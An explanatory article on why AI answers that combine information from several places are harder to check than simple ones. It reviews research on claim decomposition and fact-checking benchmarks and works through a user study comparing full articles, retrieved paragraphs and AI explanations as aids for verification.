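# Why AI Answers That Combine Information Are Harder to Check Than Simple Ones

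## What does it mean to check an AI answer, and what makes an answer synthesized?

People use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and AI search, to find a date in a document, list the side effects in a trial report or sum up a court file. Some of the answers are wrong, so the usual advice is to check them against the source. To do this, a person finds the part of the source that bears on the answer, compares the two, and accepts or rejects the answer. Some answers can be checked with a glance at one sentence, while others can require reading the whole document.

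A single news article offers both kinds. *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie* (Sutherland, Bamber and Lambin, 2025), published on the news site The Conversation, describes a field trial. The capercaillie is a ground-nesting grouse, and fewer than 500 remain in Scotland. Pine martens, relatives of the weasel, eat its eggs. The researchers left deer carrion in the forest during the nesting season, reasoning that a well-fed marten has less reason to hunt for nests.

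For an experiment on how people check AI answers, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a language model fill in a table of facts about this article. Under "location of the study", the model entered Scotland, United Kingdom. Under "main finding", it wrote that feeding the predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%.

A reader can check the location against one sentence, in which the researchers write that they spread the carrion over 600 square kilometres of the Cairngorms national park in north-eastern Scotland. The same sentence rules out "Alberta, Canada", the wrong answer that Irons and colleagues prepared for this entry.

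The main finding takes longer to check. Its first two numbers come from a paragraph about artificial nests, which the researchers built and stocked with chicken eggs. Pine martens raided 53% of them in places without carrion and 22% in places with it. The 130% appears five paragraphs later and comes from a different measurement, in which motion-activated cameras filmed real capercaillie hens and their chicks. A reader has to find both paragraphs, compare all three numbers, and then consider whether another result in the article should be the main finding instead. One possible alternative is that 85% of the hens had chicks where predators were fed, against 37% elsewhere. A careful reader might also question the 130%, because the same sentence gives 1.9 chicks per hen in the fed areas and "half that" in the others, which is a rise of only 100%.

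In the wrong version of this answer, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%. The article contains no count of predator sightings, but you have to read all of it to be sure.

### Claims, evidence scope and supporting information

The location is a *simple answer*, a single short piece of information that a reader can check in one place in the source. The main finding is a *synthesized answer*, which combines information from several places in one or more texts. Synthesized answers are usually lists, summaries or overall conclusions.

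A *claim* is one statement within an answer that can be true or false by itself. "Scotland" is one claim. The main finding contains at least four: the researchers fed the predators, nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, chicks per hen rose by 130%, and the feeding caused both changes. The heading of the table entry adds a fifth, that this is what the article mainly found. Automatic checkers often start by dividing an answer in a similar way. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), a model breaks an answer into its factual claims and looks for a sentence that supports each one. The score is the share of claims that have a supporting sentence, so an answer with four supported claims out of five would get 80%, no matter which claim lacked support.

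*Evidence scope* is how much of the source someone must read to settle a claim. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had read recent novels to write matched pairs of true and false claims about them. Annotators judged 121 of the pairs and found that one or two sentences could settle 12.4% of them, a single longer passage could settle 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% needed the whole book. The claims were meant to strain a model's grasp of a long text, so these shares are no guide to everyday AI answers. In the capercaillie example, a reader can check the location from one sentence, but needs a passage to check the fall from 53% to 22% if they want to know whose nests these were, and the whole article to check "main finding".

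A claim with a small scope can still be hard to check. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a document that says water boils at 212°F and a claim that it boils at 100°C. The evidence is one short sentence, yet a model built for checking claims rejected the claim because "100°C" appears nowhere in the document.

*Supporting information* is the full text, excerpts, citations or explanation that a system shows to help a user check an answer. Excerpts often come from *passage retrieval*, the automatic selection of the few passages that best match a question or answer. An *AI explanation* is model-generated text that gives reasons why an answer is or is not supported. Unlike an excerpt, an explanation is itself AI output and can be wrong too.

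### Faithful to the source, or true

A claim is *faithful* if the source text supports it, whether or not the source itself is right. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed testing this by putting "according to this source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. For example, the claim "the study took place in Scotland" passes if a reader would agree that, according to the article, it did. They deliberately left the quality of the source to other methods. Researchers still make much the same distinction. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for instance, separates factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which contradict, ignore or add to the text the model was given.

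An answer can be true without being faithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had models summarize BBC news articles in one sentence each. One model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London correctly dated the election to 2016, but the year is nowhere in the article. The summary also got his surname and party wrong. More than 90% of the details the models added from outside the articles were wrong, though these models were much weaker than today's.

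An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false. The University of Aberdeen's *Scotland's capercaillie population offered extinction lifeline*, a press release about the artificial nests, gives the research area as 60 square kilometres. The journal article behind it, *Evaluating diversionary feeding as a method to resolve conservation conflicts* (Bamber, Kortland and colleagues, 2024), reports nests spread over 600 square kilometres. The smaller figure may be a slip, or it may be the total area of the 60 one-kilometre squares that contained the nests. Either way, an AI that answered "60 square kilometres" from the press release alone would pass the "according to" test but mislead its user about the size of the study area.

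A faithful answer is also little evidence that the input was true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared sentences that models wrote from factual data with those they wrote from the same data altered to be false. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness was only 0.049 points lower for the false data.

The capercaillie answer falls between the two ideas. Its "nest predation" figures cover only predation by pine martens on artificial nests. When badgers and other predators are included, Bamber and colleagues lost about 65% of their nests without feeding and 37% with it. Irons and colleagues counted the AI's answer as correct, which seems reasonable for a one-line summary, but a strict reader could object that it omits two of the article's qualifications. Without them, a reader could wrongly take the figures to cover all nest losses.

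The 130% has a different problem, which is that the estimates behind it are uncertain. The study of real hens, *Empirical evidence that diversionary feeding increases productivity in ground-nesting birds* (Bamber, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025), estimated 0.82 chicks per hen without feeding and 1.90 with it, a rise of about 130%, so "half that" in the news article was loose rounding. But the plausible range was 0.35 to 1.29 for the first estimate and 1.24 to 2.55 for the second, so the true rise could be a good deal smaller or larger than 130%. The news article omits these ranges, so checking an answer against it would not reveal them. Checking an answer against its source shows whether the answer is faithful to the source, but not whether the source itself is wrong or incomplete.

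### What counts as synthesis

"Synthesized" covers several different operations, and each gives the checker a different job.

The simplest form of synthesis is listing. The model's answer about threats to the capercaillie included predators, changes in spring weather caused by climate change, and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. Someone checking this list must confirm each item and then look for missing threats. Another form is condensing. The main finding condenses two measurements into one sentence, so the checker must ask what was left out and whether it mattered.

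Drawing an inference from several passages produces a statement that none of them contains. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source with the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. That total is not in the source, so to check it a reader has to add up the three times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

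Weighing means deciding which of several things matters most, and generalizing means moving from particular cases to a broader statement. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of generalizing, the claim that a restaurant's customers find its food subpar. One review calls the food "horrible" and another complains about the broth. Neither alone supports a claim about customers in general, and a checker would also want to know how many reviewers liked their meal.

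*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) defines synthesis as collecting information from multiple sources and reasoning over it to reach coherent insights. Its 120 test questions are based on that definition. Counting and comparing was the most common data analysis operation, at about 34%, followed by spotting trends (21%) and ranking (20%). Averages, correlations and finding anomalies made up nearly all the rest.

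Length is a poor guide to whether an answer is synthesized or how hard it is to check. A long recipe step taken from a single paragraph is no more synthesized than the one-word answer "Scotland". Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, studied answers made entirely of snippets of about 1,000 characters copied from web pages. Such an answer can fill a screen, but a reader can still check each snippet against the page it came from.

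A short answer can be heavily synthesized. If someone asks for the main cause of the capercaillie's decline and the AI replies "climate change", a reader checking the answer must find every cause that Sutherland and colleagues discuss and compare how much weight they give to each. They write that changes in spring weather are "driving" the decline across Europe and that the recovery of the pine marten is "contributing" to it in Scotland, so the answer looks right for Europe but is a judgment call for Scotland. Paul and colleagues' questions also have concise answers. One asks which countries outside the ASEAN group of Southeast Asian states had, by 2023, regained at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore, and whether people came mainly for business or tourism. The answer would be a few country names with "business" or "tourism" beside each, but answering a question in the set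 requires visiting 4.2 web pages on average.

Ordinary tools now give people synthesized answers. Irons and colleagues point to AI search from Google and Perplexity, where an answer comes with links to full web pages, and to document tools. Elicit fills in tables from research papers and shows the passages closest to each entry, while Nuix and Legora compile tables of details from large collections of legal documents.

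The most heavily synthesized kind of AI answer is probably the *deep research report*, a long, cited report that an AI agent writes after searching many sources. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, distinguish this from deep search, in which an agent searches the web for one specific fact. The typical failures they list for deep research agents include relying too heavily on one source when others contradict it, and filling gaps in the evidence with unsupported material. The first failure is hard to catch by checking citations, because the cited page does support the claim and the page that contradicts it may not be cited at all.

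### Why accuracy hides missed errors

Researchers measure how well people check answers by giving them answers known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they accept. The obvious score, accuracy, is the share of all answers that a person judges correctly, and it can be badly misleading.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 30 of them are wrong. A user who accepts every answer without checking is right about 70 of them, which is 70% accuracy. But the user's *error detection rate*, the share of wrong answers that users judge wrong, is 0%. The *acceptance rate*, the share of all answers that users judge correct, is 100%.

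With 30 wrong answers in 100, the arithmetic is:

accuracy = 0.7 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.3 × (error detection rate)

The right answers carry more than twice the weight of the wrong ones, so a generous user can miss a lot of errors at little cost to the score. Four imaginary users show how far the measures can come apart:

| What the user accepts | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Error detection rate |
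|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 50 right, 10 wrong | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| 49 right, 21 wrong | 70% | 58% | 30% |
| 70 right, none wrong | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The first two users have the same accuracy. One did no checking, and the other caught 20 of the 30 errors but also rejected 20 correct answers.

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answers when they are wrong. The first user does this with all 30 wrong answers. Irons and colleagues, who also made 30% of their answers wrong on average, treat an acceptance rate of about 70% as appropriate, and a rate well above that is a warning sign. But a rate of exactly 70% proves little by itself, since the third user in the table reaches it by accepting answers at random.

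Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true share of wrong answers, so there is no such benchmark. Accuracy also overstates how well careless users check answers, and does so more as AI improves. If only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, a user who accepts everything is 95% accurate but detects no errors.

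## Why does combining information make an answer harder to check?

Accuracy calculations treat each answer as either right or wrong. An answer that combines information contains several claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong. To be sure the answer is right, a reader has to check every claim and how the claims fit together.

### More claims, more chances of error

Suppose an answer makes *n* claims and each has a probability *p* of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one is:

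1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one claim is right, and multiplying *n* of these together gives the chance that all of them are. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error. With 20 claims the chance is about 33%, and with 50 it is 64%. Ordinary chatbot answers can easily contain 20 claims. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracted an average of 24.5 facts per answer from two models' replies to real users' prompts.

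Independence means that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice errors often cluster, since a model that confuses two studies may get the location, the sample size and the result all wrong. The same number of errors then falls in fewer answers, leaving more answers with none. If the 20 claims were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error would be only 2%. However the errors cluster, the chance of at least one can't exceed *n* times *p*, which is 40% here.

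The same formula applies to the checker's own mistakes. A reader who checks all 20 claims but catches each error only half the time will miss at least one error in about 18% of answers. A reader who wrongly doubts 2% of correct claims will doubt at least one claim in about a third of 20-claim answers that contain no errors.

### Some claims take the whole text to settle

Some claims take far more reading to check than others, depending largely on their wording, but the formula counts them all equally. A reader can confirm that a report mentions something by finding one passage, but has to read the whole report to confirm that it never does.

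| Claim | To confirm it, find | To refute it, find |
|---|---|---|
| "The report mentions X" | One passage | Nothing about X in the whole text |
| "The report never mentions X" | Nothing about X in the whole text | One passage |
| "Every site lost nests" | Losses at each site | One site without losses |
| "The threats are A, B and C" | A passage for each threat, and no other threat in the whole text | One passage naming a fourth threat, or no mention of A, B or C in the whole text |
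| "The decline is mainly due to X" | All the causes and their weights, unless the text ranks them itself | The same |

Claims with "never", "all" or "mainly" are common in summaries, because a summary describes the whole text. That text can also be very long, like the novels in Karpinska and colleagues' study.

In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) also distinguish confirming a claim from refuting it. They warn that a lack of support in a database isn't evidence that a claim is false, because the database may be incomplete. A reader checking only whether an answer is faithful can reject a claim for lack of support, but still has to establish that the support is missing.

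This matters because a reader checking an AI error will seldom find a sentence that contradicts it. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators compared 320 claims from AI answers with search results. The results contradicted only nine claims. For another 128, they neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. The annotators saw only titles and short snippets, so the full sources might have contained more contradictions. Still, a reader who skims for a conflicting sentence and finds none has learned fairly little about whether the claim is correct.

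### True facts can make a false whole

Many errors concern how claims relate to each other, such as whether one event came before another or caused it, whether two results contrast, or whether two statements are about the same person. An answer with *n* claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 claims make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. Most pairs have no relation worth checking, and no reader would go through them all, so the reader has to notice which ones matter.

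Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that language models can combine true facts about different people into a false biography. They collected 500 names that each belong to several Wikipedia entries and had language models write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, from American football.

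On FActScore, a common automatic measure that checks facts one by one, the Hanley biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee instead grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, and checked each group against a single person's page. Annotators scored 300 biographies both ways, 100 from each of three models. Grouping lowered the average score from 98.3% to 92.1% for ChatGPT, from 91.9% to 83.2% for a model called Tulu, and from 94.8% to 78.4% for Llama. Llama scored higher than Tulu when facts were checked one by one because it was good at copying sentences from its sources, but it mixed up different people more often. Citations would not have helped much, since each sentence could cite a page that supported it.

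The names were chosen to cause confusion and the models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's models make this mistake. They do show that a fact-by-fact check can miss the mistake. Chiang and Lee also point to false claims about causes, which neither score covers. For example, Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but the first fact does not cause the second.

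The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. They listed the events in each correct summary, shuffled them, and had a model write a new summary that presented the shuffled order as the real one. In one example, a man is violent, and afterward his partner leaves him and goes out with someone else. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

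Zheng and colleagues set the difficulty by the share of event pairs they reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. For a summary of 20 events, the hardest level would mean reversing between about 10 and 28 of the 190 pairs. They then measured how often automatic checkers rated a correct summary above a false one, where guessing would give 50%:

| How the checker worked | Average score |
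|---|---|
| Fact by fact (FActScore) | 50.45% |
| Sentence by sentence (best result) | 56.63% |
| Whole summary against whole source (best result) | 64.23% |
| Fact by fact, plus the order of events | 65.25% |

The fact-by-fact checker and the best whole-summary checker both used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap between them comes from the method. Stronger models would probably do better when reading the whole summary, but they could do little to improve the fact-by-fact method, because every event it looked up really did happen.

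Later models have a related weakness. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. The most obvious part of each claim was true, and a checker could find the error only by combining several pieces of evidence. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims, which got a single detail wrong, such as a number. On the trial reports, GPT-5.4 rejected 94.1% of the ordinary false claims but 88.7% of the ones that required combining evidence. Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 86.6% to 73.9%. Some of the smaller gaps, of two or three points, could be due to chance.

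When the researchers also gave the models a list of the relevant facts, the results did not consistently improve. The models did better when the researchers added statements of how the facts fitted together. Those statements do part of the checking for the models, but the contrast suggests that the main difficulty was combining the facts rather than finding them.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, and someone who checks only the claims it makes will not notice the omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines what happens to the facts of a news article when several AI models discuss them. It reports that even when many of the facts survive, they can mislead if caveats, conditions or counterevidence are lost. The capercaillie answer had a mild form of this problem, since it did not mention that the nests were artificial.

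### Evidence that needs interpreting

People looking at the same evidence sometimes disagree about whether it is enough to support a claim. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 50 claims, and all three agreed on 41. The researchers traced some of the other nine disagreements to slips, such as a misread name, and some to wording, such as whether evidence that something "could" happen supports a claim that it "can". Others involved long, complex claims, or evidence that supported a claim only through a further step of reasoning, which an annotator could miss. Nine cases are too few to show how common each cause is. But combining information tends to produce long claims and indirect evidence, so disagreements like these are probably more common for synthesized answers than for simple ones.

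One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A reader can confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. Another example is the claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which a reader would have to infer from many documents.

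More searching settled few of these cases. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that the snippets had left undecided and read the full web pages, which confirmed only one. Two others were too vague to check. They searched further on the remaining 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

### Does it help to split an answer into claims?

One remedy is to split the answer into *atomic claims* and check each one separately. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a fact that can't be divided further without losing meaning and that a reader can understand and verify without its context.

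Splitting works well on errors within a single claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model judges a three-part claim all at once and overlooks a contradiction of the third part because the evidence for the other two is strong. If the model judges each part separately and rejects the whole claim when any part fails, it can catch the error, and the user learns which part is wrong. For claims involving numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro-F1, a score that gives each type of verdict equal weight, by 31.6%.

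Other experiments found that splitting helped little or even did harm. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it barely changed GPT-4's results, had mixed effects on smaller checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

Whether splitting a claim into parts makes it easier to check may depend partly on whether each part has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.06 when each sub-claim came with matching evidence. On another dataset, where the sub-claims had no evidence of their own, the score fell by about 0.07. If this is right, splitting helps most with claims that a single passage can settle, which were already easier to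 check.

There is also no agreed way to split a text into claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. A score such as "90% of claims supported" therefore depends partly on how the text was split. The error formula is affected too, because cutting the same answer into more pieces does not add errors, so *p* must fall as *n* rises.

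The more serious objection is that splitting an answer into separate facts can remove what needs checking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that an automatic method had extracted from AI answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewelry, but the extracted fact mentioned only the drop. The method extracted an average of 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 statements about how things were related in time or by cause. Those missed statements are few, but getting even one cause wrong can undermine an answer.

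Defenders of splitting reply that the problem is careless splitting. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model lists the causes, time sequences, comparisons and negations in a sentence before dividing it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a similar step to restore relations that the split left out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had models look for lost conditions and relations and write them back in. This reduced the missing relations by 37%, which is useful but leaves most of them missing.

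Another approach is to keep each fact together with its conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A crude split produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which drops both the date and the exclusion. The method stores the population as a core fact with the date and the exclusion attached, so a checker can mark any of the three as wrong. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human ones by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two older methods. The improvement is small, and biographies contain few of the complicated relations that cause the most trouble.

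Checking a long report takes another step, because its sentences depend on one another. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about solar cells. One sentence says, with a citation, that certain cells have passed 45% efficiency. The next attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different materials, without a citation. The paper's checker traces the second sentence back to the first and tests it against the source cited there.

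All these repairs turn relations back into claims, which somebody still has to check. Liu, Rao and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash list the parts of each claim before judging it. Combined with a strict instruction to accept only what the evidence supports, this step caught more of the false combinations but also made the model reject more true claims. With a lenient instruction, the model caught fewer false combinations and rejected fewer true claims. In their survey, Kekatos and colleagues found no work that states when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that preserves truth might lose what the original wording implied.

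Some claims cannot be split into parts that are each quick to check. "The threats are A, B and C" makes three claims that a reader can look up one by one, and a fourth, that there are no other threats, which the reader can check only by reading the whole text.

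## How do people do when they check simple and synthesized answers side by side?

Most of the experiments described so far tested software checkers, but Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested people. In the experiment that produced the capercaillie answers, they asked 162 people to check a mix of simple and synthesized answers, and varied what participants could check them against.

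### How the experiment worked

The participants were members of the US public, about 41 years old on average. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $12 an hour for a task that took about 17 minutes.

Each person checked answers about three news articles on threatened animals. One was the capercaillie article, and another was about the plains-wanderer, a ground-dwelling Australian bird. Researchers had found 272 of the birds in a kind of habitat where nobody had recorded them before, according to the University of Adelaide's *Critically endangered plains-wanderer found in unfamiliar territory* (2025). The third reported the discovery of Leadbeater's possum, a small marsupial, in New South Wales.

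For each article, a table gave five answers: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Each person had 15 answers in total. Irons and colleagues counted the location and technology as simple answers, and the other three, which were lists or summaries, as synthesized ones.

The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong by inserting a false place, such as Alberta, or an invented finding. A person checking 15 answers would typically have seen four or five errors.

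The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 54, each with a different kind of supporting information:

- **Full article.** People could open the whole article as a PDF, zoom in and search it.
- **Three paragraphs.** People saw the paragraphs that best matched the answer they were checking. The retrieval method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It matches words rather than meanings.
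- **AI explanation.** People saw a short text in which a model gave reasons for or against the answer.

People in the last two groups could not open the article itself.

How the explanations were made matters for the results. Irons and colleagues prompted a model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations unchanged. But they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants expected an independent check.

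Participants clicked a button next to an answer to see the supporting information. They then marked the answer right or wrong and rated how sure they were from 1 to 5. After the last article, they filled in a survey about workload, trust and how useful they found the supporting information.

Irons and colleagues discarded a person's answers on an article if they seemed not to have used the supporting information. People given the PDF had to open it once per article, and those given paragraphs or explanations had to open them for at least four of the five answers. The researchers also discarded answers on any article that a person spent less than 30 seconds on, and replaced people who lost two or more articles this way. So the results describe people who at least looked at the evidence. Many users of ordinary AI tools probably don't, and they would catch fewer errors.

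### Explanations were fastest, and people accepted more

| Average for each group | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Usefulness of the supporting information (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
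| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

People given paragraphs took 28% less time per answer than people given the full article, and people given explanations took 45% less. The differences between all three groups were statistically significant. These times cover only the answers that people judged correctly. The articles were short, so the time saved would presumably be greater with a long report or a court file.

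The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .08). If the kind of supporting information made no difference, gaps this large would still appear about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the three groups differed, and it doesn't show that they were equally accurate. A person who accepted everything would score about 70%. The explanation group scored 80.8%, about 11 points above that baseline, while the full-article group scored 85.7%, about 16 points above it.

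The groups differed far more in how often they accepted answers. People with the full article accepted 71.5% of answers, close to the appropriate rate of about 70%. People with explanations accepted 86.5%, significantly above that rate, and people with paragraphs accepted 64.7%, significantly below it.

Despite these differences, people's confidence was nearly the same in all three groups. The people with explanations rated their supporting information the most useful, on a scale that included whether it had improved their performance.

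People given the explanations also trusted the AI's answers more, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for people given the full article. The explanations seem to have made the answers look more reliable, even though people did not trust the explanations themselves any more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs.

Across all participants, those who trusted the AI's answers more also accepted more of them (a correlation of .57, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of this correlation must come from the explanation group, which had high trust and high acceptance. It is also unclear whether trust led people to accept answers or accepting answers led them to trust the AI, because they rated their trust after the task. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted most of the answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate, and that this trust could then make them less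 critical.

### How many errors did people catch?

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to estimate the error detection rate. Call accuracy *A*, the acceptance rate *C*, the error detection rate *D* and the share of right answers that people accepted *R*. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

A = 0.7R + 0.3D

C = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − D)

The right answers that people accepted count toward both totals. Subtracting the second line from the first removes them and leaves A − C = 0.6D − 0.3, so:

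D = 1/2 + (A − C)/0.6

For the full article this gives 1/2 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or about 74%. Adding the two lines instead gives *R*. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the results would look like this:

| | Error detection rate | Errors caught (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 22 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 24 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 12 | 1 |

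The three groups made similar numbers of mistakes, between 14 and 19 per 100 answers, but they made different kinds. People with explanations almost never rejected a right answer, but they missed 18 of the 30 errors. People with paragraphs missed only six errors but rejected 11 right answers.

These rates are estimates based on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group, which can't be quite true, especially after the researchers discarded some articles. If 4 of the 15 answers were wrong, the rates would be about 77%, 85% and 39%. If 5 were wrong, they would be 71%, 78% and 41%. The explanation group's rate is far lower than the others either way.

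Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the results were consistent with the estimates. People with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than those with the full article (*d* = 1.18) or paragraphs (*d* = 1.78). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these benchmarks are arbitrary.

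Another way to express a gap is the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other, which is 50% when the groups are equal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person with the full article would outscore a person with explanations about 80% of the time, and a person with paragraphs would do so about 90% of the time.

The researchers report no such gap between the full article and the paragraphs, so the estimated lead of 81% over 74% may be due to chance. People with paragraphs also rejected more answers of every kind, which by itself would lead them to catch more errors.

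By these estimates, a person with explanations, at 25.4 seconds an answer, would get through 100 answers in about 42 minutes and catch 12 errors. With the full article, they would take about 76 minutes and catch 22. Both come to roughly 0.29 errors a minute. With paragraphs, they would catch more, at 0.44 a minute. The comparison is rough because the times leave out misjudged answers, but it suggests that people with explanations saved time mainly by checking less.

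The 40% may reflect the model and its prompt more than the readers' judgment. People in the explanation group had no article, so they could rely only on the explanation and their general knowledge. If the explanations contradicted 40% of the wrong answers and supported the rest, a reader who believed every explanation would catch exactly 40% of the errors. The figure is still a fair measure of how people do when they can see only an explanation of this kind, but better explanations could change it a lot.

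### Synthesized answers were harder, and the kind of support mattered more

After the main analysis, Irons and colleagues split the results by type of answer. People were less accurate and less confident on synthesized answers than on simple ones. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were .27 for accuracy and .37 for confidence.

This measure compares the variation that an effect accounts for with the variation left over:

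partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

Each SS is a sum of squared differences. With two types of answer, the effect size can also be calculated from *F*, the result of the statistical test. For accuracy, *F* was 59.42 with 159 degrees of freedom (the number of people minus the number of groups), so the effect size was 59.42/(59.42 + 159) = .27.

Every person judged both types of answer, so the calculation can set aside the fact that some people are better checkers than others overall. This makes the leftover variation smaller and the measure larger. Lakens gives an example in which the same two sets of scores yield .26 if they come from different people and .71 if they come from the same people. The measure therefore does not mean that the type of answer explains 27% of the differences in accuracy.

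The gap between the two readings can be even wider. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes a group of people who took a memory test twice, 10 years apart. Time explained only 2.5% of all the variation in scores, because people differed so much to begin with, but the same data give a partial eta squared of about .54. So the usual benchmarks, by which .14 is already large, don't suit an experiment like the one at CSIRO.

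The .27 does show that the drop in accuracy was fairly consistent from person to person. A rough calculation from the same *F* suggests that the average drop was about 0.6 times the spread of individual drops. If those drops follow a bell curve, around 73% of people did worse on synthesized answers than on simple ones.

The supporting information affected accuracy only for the synthesized answers. On the simple ones, the three groups did not differ significantly. A reader checking where a study took place may do about as well with a good paragraph, or even an explanation, as with the whole article.

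On the synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations (*d* = 0.57, p = .02). A randomly chosen person with the article would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person with explanations about 66% of the time. Over all 15 answers, the two groups were 4.9 percentage points apart. If they were equally accurate on the six simple answers, the whole gap came from the nine synthesized ones, where it would be about eight points.

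People with the full article were also more accurate on synthesized answers than people with paragraphs. This difference was not significant (p = .08), but it still deserves attention. The test result implies a *d* of about 0.47, not much below the 0.57 for explanations. Before the correction for multiple comparisons, p would have been about .02. The correction is good practice because running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. But Irons and colleagues chose groups of 54 to detect medium-sized effects, and with groups that small, a real difference of 0.47 would often fail to reach significance.

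Their main recommendation is passage retrieval, which they consider a reasonable compromise because people judged answers about as well with it as with the full text. The data support that fairly well for simple answers and for the mix as a whole. For synthesized answers, people were probably somewhat less accurate with paragraphs than with the full text, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

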